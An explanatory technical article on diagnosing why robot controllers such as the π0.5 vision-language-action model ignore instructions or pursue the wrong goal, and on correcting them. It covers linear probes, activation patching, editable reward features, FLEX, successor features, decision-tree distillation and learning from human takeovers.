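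Some VLAs seem to depend heavily on position. Grant and colleagues describe one that put a can of soup into a basket on command, but dropped the soup off the table when they moved the basket five centimetres. On a real arm running π0.5, however, the robot went to an object's new position after they moved it by 10 to 15 centimetres. When they overwrote activations in its action expert with ones recorded during an earlier run, a form of activation patching, the robot instead went to the object's old position in all 50 trials and closed its gripper there, regardless of whether anything was there. The late layers of the action expert thus seem to store where to move rather than which object to find, though the network can update that location when its activations aren't overwritten.

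### What a linear probe can show

Behavioural tests cannot show whether the network registered the word "sink" at all. For that, researchers often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from activations. Jiang and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. They combined each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six possible instructions, ran the network on all 60 combinations and recorded the activations in each layer.
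2. Within a layer, they averaged the vectors of all the instruction's tokens into one vector h and put its entries on a common scale.
3. For each possible target c, they fitted a score s_c = w_c · h + b_c that should be 1 when c is the requested object and 0 otherwise. The fitting minimises the squared error plus λ‖W‖², a penalty that keeps the probe's weights W small.
4. They tested the probe on combinations left out of the fitting, taking the object with the highest score as its answer.

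The network's own weights stayed fixed. In both VLAs, before and after fine-tuning, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, even while the robots mostly reached for a different one. Grant and colleagues similarly found that probes could identify the type of instruction, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99 per cent accuracy.

Accurate decoding does not show that the controller uses the information. Suppose a layer has two activations, r, which is 1 when the owner asks for the sink and 0 when she asks for the stove, and v, which is 1 when a stove is in view. The controller computes

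drive to stove = 0 × r + 1 × v

A probe with weights 1 and 0 reads the request perfectly from r, but the controller gives r a weight of zero, so the request never affects the arm.

A probe can also score well because its task is easy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training a second probe of the same kind on labels assigned to each word at random, and defines selectivity as the difference between the two probes' accuracies. A probe with 99 per cent accuracy on the real labels and 95 per cent on the random ones has a selectivity of only 4 percentage points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

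In the grocery experiment, the selectivity would probably be close to zero. The item's name is part of the instruction, so a probe that can recognise ten names can learn ten arbitrary labels for them just as easily. The result shows that the network still distinguishes "milk" from "ketchup", but not that it has connected "milk" with the carton on the table. A harder test would be to train the probe to predict the *position* of the requested object and then try it on new layouts, which requires both the words and the image. Running the same probe on the word vectors before the first layer, and on an untrained network of the same design, would also provide useful comparisons.

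To show that a controller uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and watch the robot. Grant and colleagues removed the directions their probes had used to predict upcoming movements, and the rollouts failed. But removing almost anything might make a robot fail, so such a test needs a comparison with random directions. The team made a similar comparison in their copying experiments, where random activations of the same size disrupted π0.5 but did not make it perform the other task.

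### Action readouts, attention and saliency maps

Jiang and colleagues made two further measurements. The first, which they call an action lens, applies the network's final output step to its intermediate layers to give a rough idea of the movement each layer is preparing. They changed the instruction and compared the resulting movements with those the original instruction produced for the same images. Random sentences generally changed the movements most, followed by naming a different object from the scene, then naming something absent from it. The instruction therefore does affect how the network computes movement. But the comparison gives only the size of the change, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean that the arm is turning towards the milk. The team also analysed just one successful run per controller.

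The second measurement estimates how much each kind of input contributes to the action through attention. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6 to 27.9 per cent on LIBERO, 9.7 per cent on the real robot and about 1.7 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks. Jiang and colleagues consider these contributions weak, but it is hard to say how large they should be, because choosing between two bottles may need only a small contribution from the instruction. In one example, the researchers changed the requested item from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, and attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, which the arm then picked up.

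Fine-tuning may have contributed to this. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's representations of the instructions were grouped by the requested object, but afterwards those in the middle layers were grouped mainly by scene. Jiang and colleagues state that neither this shift nor the attention results establishes a cause.

How an instruction reaches the action may matter as much as how strongly it affects it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports on blocking two routes in π0.5. In one, the image tokens take in the object names, which helps the network locate the object, and in the other, the instruction affects the action directly. The two routes had opposite effects on reaching, and the paper proposes strengthening the first and suppressing the second. Results for one network may not carry over to another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*,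 used activation patching to find where the instruction matters during action generation. In GR00T N1.7 it mattered mainly in early layers that read from the vision-language part, while in π0.5 its effect was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones.

Saliency maps, another common tool, highlight the parts of a camera image that most affect a network's output. One way to make them is to blur each patch in turn and measure how much the action changes. A bright patch over the stove would give the cup arm's owner a good reason to try moving the stove. It would not prove that the stove is the destination, because an arm that steers around a hot stove also responds strongly to it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) altered games to test explanations that people had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. They concluded that the maps are better for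 exploring than for explaining, so an engineer who uses one to choose an experiment still needs to run it.

### Telling the four faults apart

For the cup arm, the faults should produce roughly these results:

| Fault | New instruction, same scene | Stove moved or removed | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | The arm heads for the sink and fails there | It still fails at the sink | A probe finds the sink's position |
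| Misunderstood word | The arm goes to a wrong place that depends on the word | It makes the same mistake, though "basin" may work | A probe finds the wrong place's position |
| Instruction encoded but not used | The arm goes to the stove | With no stove in view, it goes to the sink | A probe finds the sink's position, and strengthening the instruction's effect changes the destination |
| Wrong objective | The arm goes to the stove | It goes wherever its own rule leads, such as the moved stove or the old spot | Either probe result is possible |

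Real failures can be harder to classify. An arm that has never learned to use a sink may go to the stove instead, which looks like a wrong goal until a test with no stove in the room shows that the arm can't use the sink. A robot can also have several faults at once, as π0 apparently did, going to a competing object in some runs and failing because of poor handling in others.

The third and fourth faults overlap, since an arm that ignores its instruction does, in effect, have a goal of its own. The distinction is still useful for choosing a correction. If the instruction is present but too weak, strengthening it may be enough. Fang and colleagues tried this by computing each movement twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerating the difference:

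a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Fang and colleagues set ω to 1.5 for π0.5. If the cup arm would move 10 centimetres towards the stove without the instruction and 6 with it, the formula gives 10 + 1.5 × (6 − 10), or 4 centimetres. In LIBERO-CF, the method raised π0.5's rate of contact with the requested object from 30.8 to 40.5 per cent, and to 46.3 per cent when a separately trained network without language supplied a_without. So in at least some of the failed runs, the instruction was shifting the arm's movement in the right direction, but not by enough. Completed tasks rose less, from 13.2 per cent to 16.8 and 21.7 per cent respectively, and Fang and colleagues note that the method cannot create a skill the controller lacks.

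## Changing the goal where the controller keeps it explicit

If the tests show that the kitchen arm has the wrong objective, correcting it is easiest when the trained controller keeps its goal in a form that a person can read. Some robots plan with a reward that has named terms and learned weights. Others run a network that takes the goal as an input. An engineer can also try to replace the network with a readable program and edit that. Each approach is limited by the names and inputs that someone chose beforehand.

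### A reward with named terms

Suppose the arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. Its planner takes the route with the highest reward:

R = θ·Φ = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Φ is a list of features, which are measurable properties of a route, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. There are far fewer of these weights than in a neural network, perhaps two or three, and each applies to a named feature. The robot usually learns the weights from people's demonstrations, by looking for values that give the demonstrated routes a high reward.

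| Route | Length | Closeness to laptop | Reward with length at −1 | Reward with length and closeness both at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.1 | −1.4 | −1.5 |

If only route length counts, the arm takes route A, right past the laptop. It takes route B once someone adds closeness to the laptop with a weight of −1.

B is 0.4 longer than A and 0.7 less close to the laptop, so the arm chooses B only when the weight on closeness is below about −0.57. An owner who set it to −0.5 would see no change and might think the edit had failed. The edit doesn't affect planning on a table without a laptop, because closeness is then zero for every route.

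### Correcting the weights by pushing the arm

Few owners would want to type in weights. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, let people change them by pushing the robot. Robots had usually treated a push as a disturbance: the arm gave way, then went back to its old path as soon as the person let go. Bajcsy's group treated the push as evidence that the reward was wrong, and used it as follows:

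1. The program takes the force of the push and bends the planned route smoothly in that direction. The bent route, ξ_H, is its estimate of what the person wanted.
2. It compares the features of ξ_H with those of the planned route, ξ_R, and shifts the weights by the difference: θ_new = θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)). The number α sets how much one push counts.
3. The planner works out a new route with the new weights, and the arm follows it while the task is still under way.

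In the laptop example, the arm starts on route A with weights of −1 for length and 0 for closeness. Someone pushes it onto a bent route with a length of 1.2 and a closeness of 0.5. These differ from A's values by +0.2 and −0.3, so with α at 1 the weights become −0.8 and −0.3. Route A now scores −1.04 and B −1.15, so the arm returns to A. A second such push brings both weights to −0.6. A then scores −1.08 and B −0.90, so the arm takes B around the laptop.

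The two pushes also unintentionally changed the weight on length, from −1 to −0.6. Going round the laptop made the route longer, and the update rule adjusts the weights for all the features a push changes, whether or not the person meant to change them. If the reward had other terms, such as smoothness, route length would now count for less against them. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) call this unintended learning in *Physical Interaction as Communication* and address how to reduce it, since people often push robots imprecisely.

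Ten people tried the original method on a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. Their three tasks were to keep the cup upright, keep it near the table, and keep it away from a laptop. They attempted each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that gave way and then resumed its path. The learning robot needed significantly less force and less time in contact with the person, and it came closer to the intended behaviour. Participants gave it an average of 5.1 on a seven-point scale for whether it understood what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they did not find it any easier to predict.

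These results come from favourable conditions. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which behaviour to aim for. More importantly, the robot's reward had just two features, speed and the one that needed correcting. Bajcsy and colleagues point out that real rewards will have more, so the robot will have to work out which feature a push is meant to correct.

### Pushes about something that is not on the list

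The update rule always changes some weight, even when the person is correcting a property that has no entry in Φ. If the arm's features are length and closeness to the laptop, and its owner pushes it because the cup is tilting, the program will still find some difference in length or closeness and learn from it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a robot that could only adjust how close it stayed to the table. When a person tried to keep a mug upright, the robot learned meaningless weights and its movements oscillated.

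Their remedy is to estimate how well the available features can explain a push at all. They model the person as choosing an input u with probability

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β C_θ(u))

where C_θ is the cost of the resulting motion under weights θ. When β is large, the person almost always picks the cheapest input, and when it is zero, she pushes at random. Most earlier methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with θ. If some set of weights makes the push look sensible, β comes out high and the robot learns as usual. If no set of weights does, β comes out low and the robot hardly learns from that push.

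In a study with twelve people, this version did significantly better than the usual one when participants corrected a feature that the robot lacked, and about equally well when the robot had the feature. When the feature is missing, the robot avoids learning a wrong behaviour but still does not learn the right one, and its owner has to keep pushing it.

The check can also fail. The group asked twelve people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies. The robot's features included distance to the laptop but not distance to the body. From one starting position, some participants happened to keep the cup away from both, and from one such demonstration the robot inferred with high confidence that it should avoid the laptop. The correction was ambiguous in the same way as the coin and the wall. Demonstrations that passed close to the laptop did produce low confidence, so varied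 corrections help. One drawback of a longer feature list is that it raises the chance that some wrong combination of features will fit what the person did.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier version of this work, says that a robot should ideally add a feature when it notices one is missing, but warns that a single correction contains too little information to identify the feature. A push is only a force at one point of a route, so it can't name the thing it is about, as a spoken sentence can.

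### Editing the list of features in words

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and New York University, describes a system called FLEX that edits Φ in response to ordinary sentences. When somebody says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX puts a series of questions to a language model:

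1. **Add.** Do the existing features already cover this sentence? If they don't, the model names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes a short Python function that computes it.
2. **Generalize.** What is the purpose behind the sentence? The model may conclude that it is to protect electronic devices, and then rewrites the laptop feature so that it covers phones and calculators too.
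3. **Mask.** Is each feature still relevant? The model answers 1 or 0 for every feature in turn, and FLEX drops those that get a 0.

The robot then learns the weights θ for the new list from demonstrations. FLEX uses language only to change which features count, not how much they count, so "Stay even further away from the laptop" would not increase the laptop's weight.

The researchers first tested FLEX in a simulated 9-by-9 grid where a robot had to avoid, for example, a stove and a kettle but not a fridge. They compared it with three alternatives: ALGAE, an earlier method that only adds features; a method that starts from a long list of features and only masks them; and a single request to the language model for a complete new list. Scores run from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best.

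| Edits needed | FLEX | Adding only (ALGAE) | Masking only | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

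The researchers built these scenarios around FLEX's operations, so methods with only one of those operations fall behind, as expected. The last column is more informative because a single request could in principle produce any of the edits. It did so unreliably, scoring 0.99 when it had to add one feature and drop another but only 0.64 when it just had to add one.

The next tests used a simulated seven-jointed Franka arm that carried coffee past electronics, a candle past things that burn, or a bowling ball past things that break. Each test had five corrections in a row, with the objects changing in between. In the coffee version, the user begins with a mistaken correction, "Go near the bowl," and FLEX adds a bowl feature. The user then asks it to protect the laptop, and later to forget the bowl. In the fourth scene, a phone lies over the laptop. The arm avoids both and the user is satisfied,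 although the feature list contains only the laptop. When the laptop disappears in the fifth scene, the arm carries coffee over the phone until another sentence from the user leads FLEX to widen the laptop feature to electronics in general.

The main advantage of keeping a goal in this form is that a user could have found that fault by reading the feature list, even though watching the arm in the fourth scene could not have exposed it. A user who saw `laptop_avoidance` on the list and no entry for phones would have known what to ask for before any spill. According to the paper, FLEX usually recovered the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept its performance through all five stages, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

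Twelve people then typed their own corrections and watched the results in simulation, since some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE on task performance, understanding their intentions and leaving other behaviour alone. Compared with the masking-only method, FLEX was rated significantly higher only on understanding. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with demonstrations recorded on a physical Franka, and FLEX again learned the intended rewards, but no participant corrected a physical arm and saw it respond.

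FLEX's reliability depends on how often the language model makes the right edits. The researchers ran each operation separately 105 times and counted every output that differed from the edit they expected. Adding went wrong in 8.6 per cent of cases, generalizing in 5.7 and masking in 3.8. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would include at least one wrong edit. The near-perfect scores in the grid suggest that many wrong edits don't change the route much, at least in the current scene. The experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

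The other difficulty is that FLEX fills gaps with common sense, which a better language model would not fix. The preferences in the tests, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, were ones that nearly everybody shares. The researchers acknowledge that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If an owner wants cups kept off one wooden board because it was her grandmother's, the arm might start avoiding everything made of wood. She could at least see this in the list and undo it.

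### Giving the network a different goal

A planner with an explicit reward searches for a route each time it runs. Many robots instead use a network that outputs actions directly, and the nearest equivalent for them is goal-conditioned control. The network is trained on many goals and computes π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s given a goal g. The owner corrects the robot by supplying a different g.

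A VLA's written instruction is a goal input of this kind, and the grocery experiments showed how easily a network can learn to disregard it. Other robots follow their instructions much better. *VioLA* (2026) presents a controller for a humanoid robot that turns an instruction into body and hand motions, which a separate body controller then carries out. Its developers gave it six instructions, such as raising an arm, bending down, walking and sitting, and it followed them correctly in all 30 trials. It also completed 31 of 35 manipulation trials. The released version of GR00T N1.7 succeeded in only 5 of the 30 instruction trials, all of them standing still. None of the controllers had extra training for these tasks, though VioLA's developers ran the trials in their own laboratory. The instructions also named different movements, and no familiar object nearby competed with the requested one,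 as the ketchup did with the milk. The result shows that a written goal can govern a real robot, but the test was easier than the one π0.5 failed.

An instruction helps only if training taught the network what the words mean. Successor features offer a way to give a robot a new *reward* after training. The method, which *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced, assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, r = φ·w. During training, the robot learns for each policy π how much of every feature it can expect to collect in future:

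ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

Here the robot takes action a in state s and follows π from then on, φ₀, φ₁ and so on are the features at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The weights w do not appear in ψ. The value of the policy under any reward is then

Q(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)·w

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) explains that this lets a program evaluate an old policy directly under new reward weights. A robot with several stored policies can also choose, at each step, the action with the highest value under any of them, which is called generalized policy improvement.

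Suppose the cup arm has learned one policy that brings cups to the stove and another that brings them to the sink. The features are "cup on stove", "cup in sink" and "coffee spilled". For the first movement of each trip, the stove policy has ψ = (0.9, 0, 0.05) and the sink policy has ψ = (0, 0.8, 0.1). With w = (1, 0, −1), the stove policy is worth 0.85 and the sink policy −0.1, so the arm heads for the stove. The owner then changes w to (0, 1, −1) without changing any network weights. The stove policy is now worth −0.05 and the sink policy 0.7, so the arm puts the next cup in the sink.

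The example also shows two limits. If the arm had only ever learned the stove policy, the new w would correctly give that policy a value of −0.05, but the arm would have no better one to choose. And if the owner wanted cups on a tray, she could not express that through w, because there is no feature for it. Theoretical results reduce both limits a little. The 2016 paper proves a version of the idea that an agent should do well on a new task if it has met a similar one before, and *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees hold even when the features cannot express the new reward exactly.

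### A humanoid that accepts new rewards

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied a descendant of this method to a real Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 controllable joints. The program learns the features itself, in simulation, with recordings of human movement to keep the robot's behaviour natural. It also learns a whole family of policies π_z instead of a short list. Each policy belongs to a vector z, and the network takes z as an input. To turn a new reward r into a policy, the program samples N states s₁, …, s_N from its training data and computes

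z = (1/N) Σ r(s_i) B(s_i)

where B(s) is a learned vector that summarises state s. States with a high reward pull z towards their own vectors. If the goal is a particular pose, z is just B of that pose. The calculation is an average and involves no training.

On the real robot, Li's group used rewards for walking at a given speed and direction, raising the wrists to a given height, and sitting or crouching. Adding two rewards together made the robot walk backwards with its arms up. These demonstrations were qualitative, so the figures come from simulation. There, the group compared the version intended for the real robot with an idealised one that had complete information about the simulated world and trained without random changes to the physics. The version for the real robot fell behind most on goals specified by rewards, where it performed about 26 per cent worse, compared with about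 11 per cent for reaching a pose and 2 per cent for following a motion.

The sampling may be one reason. The program picks its states at random, so entering the same reward twice can produce different policies. For one of the two rewards that Li and colleagues examined closely, a few of these policies performed very badly. On the robot, one reward for raising an arm produced various behaviours. The owner of such a humanoid would therefore need to check each new z, whereas a programmer who types SINK twice gets the same program both times.

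The vector z can also be a poor match for the body it controls. When the researchers fixed a 4-kilogram load to the robot's torso and had it try to stand on one leg, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then searched in simulation for a better z, with which the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds, again with every network weight unchanged. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) argues more generally for adding this kind of search. The direct formula relies on the reward being approximately a weighted sum of the learned features, and the family may contain better policies than the one it picks.

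A more basic restriction is that BFM-Zero's policy receives joint angles, joint speeds, the rotation of the body and the direction of gravity, but no camera images. Its rewards can therefore describe how the robot stands and moves, but not a goal for the kitchen arm such as "the cup is in the sink", because no state it represents includes where the cup is.

### Distilling a network into a decision tree

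When a network has no readable goal input, an engineer can train a simpler program to imitate it and then edit that program. Decision trees are a common choice because people can read their conditions, such as whether the gripper is more than 0.62 metres from the wall. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced the best-known method, VIPER, partly to obtain controllers that are easier to verify formally.

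It would be simplest to record the network at work and fit a tree to the recordings. But the tree will make small mistakes, end up in states that the network never visited, and have no examples of what to do there. VIPER therefore works in rounds, which *MAVIPER* (2022) sets out clearly:

1. Run the current controller and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
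2. Ask the network what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to a growing dataset.
3. Draw a new sample from the dataset, in which states where a mistake would be costly appear more often.
4. Fit a tree to this sample with CART, a standard algorithm that repeatedly picks the question that best separates the examples.
5. After a set number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best.

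The third step samples states using the network's estimates of value. Each state gets the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), the difference between the value of following the network and the value of the worst action. If the cup arm is in open space, its best and worst moves might be worth 0.90 and 0.88, giving a weight of 0.02. Beside the tap, where the wrong move breaks the cup, they might be worth 0.90 and 0.10, giving 0.80. VIPER then samples the state beside the tap 40 times as often, so CART will use more of its questions to get the action there right. For networks that don't estimate values, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action.

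A finished tree for the cup arm, with inputs and actions reduced to the minimum, might be:

- If the gripper holds a cup and its position is below 0.58, move right.
- If the gripper holds a cup and its position is above 0.62, move left.
- If the gripper holds a cup and its position is in between, let go.

The tree shows the stove's position, 0.60. The owner can change the numbers to 0.18 and 0.22, where the sink is, and run the tree in place of the network, since editing the tree doesn't change the network it came from. In a larger tree, the same place may appear in dozens of branches with slightly different numbers, and she would have to find them all. The tree also contains only what the network did on its way to the stove. If reaching the sink means lifting the cup over a tap, the tree may have no branch for that, and changing the numbers won't add one.

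### What the conversion loses

A tree can perform worse than the network it copies even when the two agree in most states. The share of states in which they agree is called the tree's fidelity. If fidelity is 99 per cent and disagreements are independent, the tree has about a 13 per cent chance of matching the network at every step of a 200-step task. Most disagreements may be harmless, as in open space, which is why VIPER concentrates on those that do the most harm. Fidelity is therefore a poor guide to whether the robot can do the task, and an engineer has to run the tree to find out.

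Larger trees copy the original controller more closely but are harder to read. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER produces much smaller trees than DAgger, the method it builds on, but still doesn't achieve the best available trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a very deep VIPER tree isn't interpretable in a useful sense, because people can't work through it, even though one can always trace which questions led to an action. A goal is also hard to correct in a tree with ten thousand branches, because nothing in the tree explains what each branch is for.

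Sascha Marton's *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* skips the copying and trains the tree itself by reinforcement learning, with a method called SYMPOL. Gradient descent depends on how a slight change in each number would affect the result, but the answer to a yes-or-no question changes abruptly or not at all. SYMPOL therefore uses the hard yes or no when the tree acts, while the training calculation treats the answer as if it changed gradually. People read the same tree that earned the reward, so no information is lost in a conversion and there is no fidelity to measure. The tree may still do worse than a network would have.

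SYMPOL produced the tree that revealed the agent's fixed route to the top right corner. Marton corrected the agent by retraining it on randomised layouts. Editing the tree by hand would have been laborious, partly because each question in it compares a single input with a fixed number. Checking whether the goal is to the agent's right means comparing two inputs, so a tree has to handle each case separately, testing whether the agent's column is below 5 if the goal is in column 5, below 6 if the goal is in column 6, and so on. An engineer could avoid this by supplying the difference between the two positions as an extra input.

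### Choosing the concepts in advance

A concept bottleneck carries this idea further by splitting the controller into two parts and letting the first pass only a short list of named quantities to the second. In the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the first part would turn the picture into the height of the ball, the height of each paddle and perhaps the distances between them. The second part would choose a movement using only these numbers.

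Pong also shows how a bottleneck can help correct a wrong goal. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is nearly as good a guide as the ball's. An agent can learn to track the opponent's paddle and win consistently, then play badly once that paddle stops moving or disappears from the picture. With an ordinary network, an engineer would have to discover this by changing the scene and testing the agent. With a bottleneck, she can see that the second part relies on the opponent's paddle and remove that input. She should then retrain the second part, because only setting the input to zero would repeat the mistake made with the two-weight robot.

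The list limits what the agent can pursue. If it omits the speed of the ball, for example, the agent cannot aim at where the ball will be. The names on the list may also be inaccurate. The first part is usually a trained network, so its "height of the ball" may itself depend partly on the opponent's paddle. Deleting the paddle from the list would then leave some of the paddle's influence in place.

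### Robots that work from camera images

Nearly all of these methods assume that the program is given a description of the scene. FLEX's language model receives a file with the position of every object and a list of its properties, such as "metal" or "electronic", and may generalize only to properties on that list. Bobu and colleagues assume that the robot is given the positions of the objects and the person. Decision trees usually rely on an object extractor, a network that turns images into a list of objects, and the work on editable trees cites examples from video games. A home robot would need an extractor that works despite clutter, poor light and half-hidden cups. If it mistakes a steel sink for a stove, the arm will carry out the wrong goal even though the owner can read the correct one in the program.

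Without an extractor, a decision tree over raw images is of little use. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and each question in the tree would test only the brightness of one pixel. VIPER also needs a fixed set of actions. Dividing the range of each of an arm's seven joints into ten steps gives ten million combinations, whereas π0.5 produces smooth sequences of movements without choosing from a fixed set.

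A VLA like π0.5 has one explicit place where an engineer could intervene, the short subtask text it generates before it moves. She could add a rule that replaces "put the cup on the stove" with "put the cup in the sink" before the text reaches the part that computes the movement. The rule would be as readable as any line in a hand-written program, but it would work only if the arm's movements follow the text when a stove is in view. If they don't, she would have to change the network itself.

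## Retraining on human corrections

When a controller has no readable goal to edit, its owner can still correct it by training it further on examples of what it should have done. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the controller on the real task.
2. When it goes wrong, a person takes over the controls, or later goes through the recording and labels each situation with a better action.
3. An engineer adds these situations and actions to the training data.
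4. The engineer retrains the network, and the cycle starts again.

The owner of the kitchen arm would let it pick up a cup, take over with a joystick as it turned towards the stove, and steer it to the sink. After a few dozen of these corrections, an engineer would fine-tune the network on the recordings.

### Why copying demonstrations alone drifts

A fresh set of perfect deliveries to the sink, recorded instead of using the robot's own runs, would contain no examples of how to recover from mistakes, because a person who does the task well never gets into the situations that follow one. Without those examples, small errors can build up when the controller runs in a closed loop.

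Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, a wrong step costs at most 1, and the network picks a wrong action with probability ε in situations from the expert's own runs. Then

cost(robot) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε

The bound T²ε has one factor of T because the robot has T chances to make its first mistake, and another because that mistake may make all the remaining steps wrong. With an error rate of 0.001 per step and 100 steps, T²ε is 10. A robot that never recovers from its first mistake would average about 4.9 wrong steps, so the bound is the right order of magnitude for the worst case. A robot that tends to drift back on course by itself does much better.

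The remedy in the same paper is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which VIPER adapts to decision trees. Like VIPER, it works in rounds. A network trained on demonstrations controls the robot, and the expert labels every situation the robot gets into with the action he would have taken. The next network trains on all the data so far. At the end, the engineer keeps the network that does best in validation. The expert can share control in early rounds so that a poor first network doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never meet, but Ross and colleagues often got the best results by giving the robot full control after the first round.

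With enough rounds and enough data in each, at least one of the networks satisfies

cost(robot) ≤ cost(expert) + uTε_N + c

Here ε_N is the error of the best single network on the situations collected over all rounds, and c is a constant that does not grow with T. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and an error of 0.001 over 100 steps gives 0.1 mistakes, plus c.

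The contrast between 10 and 0.1 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The two error rates refer to different situations, and 0.001 may be harder for a network to reach on the robot's messy runs than on the expert's tidy ones. Even an expert also can't recover from some mistakes. If the arm drops and breaks a cup, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain copying.

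DAgger also depends on the expert's goal staying the same. The cup arm's owner has changed the destination, so her corrections contradict the old data. Suppose the data contain 300 deliveries to the stove and 30 to the sink, with similar scenes and the same instruction. A network that reproduces the mixture will choose the sink about one time in eleven. One that outputs a single average movement will head for a point one eleventh of the way from the stove to the sink. To make the first network choose the sink 95 per cent of the time by adding data alone, she would need 5,700 sink deliveries. It takes far less work to cut the old recordings at the moment the arm has lifted the cup, which keeps the examples of gripping and removes the movements to the stove.

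### What a takeover implies about the moments before it

Labelling every step is unpleasant. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from Interventions* that a person who labels actions while the robot drives cannot feel how the robot responds to them, and so reacts late and overcorrects. The earlier method HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to take over and trains only on the stretches that the person controlled.

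Retraining on corrections can teach the network the wrong behavior. If a robot wrongly carries cups to the stove and its owner always takes over just before it arrives, every new example begins near the stove and ends at the sink. None of the examples shows that the trip to the stove was the mistake, so the network could learn to carry each cup to the stove first and then to the sink.

Spencer and colleagues' answer, Expert Intervention Learning, also uses the timing of the takeover. Earlier researchers had already inferred meaning from a trainer's silence when the trainer could otherwise approve or disapprove of what the robot did. Spencer and colleagues inferred it from when the person does and doesn't take over. The method learns a cost Q for each action in each situation, with a threshold B between acceptable and unacceptable, and sorts a run into three groups:

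- While the person leaves the robot alone, its actions are good enough, so Q should be at most B.
- Just before a takeover, its actions are bad, so Q should be above B.
- During the takeover, the person's action should have a lower Q than any alternative.

Suppose B is 0, the owner takes over at step 80, and the program treats the 15 steps before that as bad. If the current Q for step 70 is −0.4, training applies a penalty of 0.4 and keeps penalizing Q until it rises above zero. The same Q at step 30 brings no penalty. The arm therefore learns to avoid approaching the stove, as well as how to move away from it.

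The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to take a sharp corner without hitting the walls. Plain copying still failed after 1,680 steps of expert driving. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions soonest, after 560 steps, 223 of them driven by the expert. Expert Intervention Learning needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them driven by the expert. But the HG-DAgger car weaved, as expected of a controller trained mostly on recoveries. It scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. The car chose among 64 short manoeuvres by a weighted sum of features, so these corrections changed an explicit cost function, much as pushes on a robot arm can.

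An owner's silence is only weak evidence that the arm has the right goal. The owner may have looked away, or may not yet know where the arm is heading, since a cup on its way to the stove and a cup on its way to the sink can follow the same path for half the trip. If the "bad" window is too short, the program labels the turn towards the stove as good, and if the window is too long, the program labels the grip as bad. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also found that an intermediate level of intervention worked best. An expert who stepped in too readily kept the car from making instructive mistakes, and one who seldom stepped in gave it too little to learn from.

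Others have since made the process faster. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, combine imitation and reinforcement learning so that a mobile robot learns from human takeovers in real time, without a reward function or earlier training.

### Experience and corrections in a large VLA

Physical Intelligence trains a successor to π0.5 with a method called RECAP, which combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human takeovers (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*).

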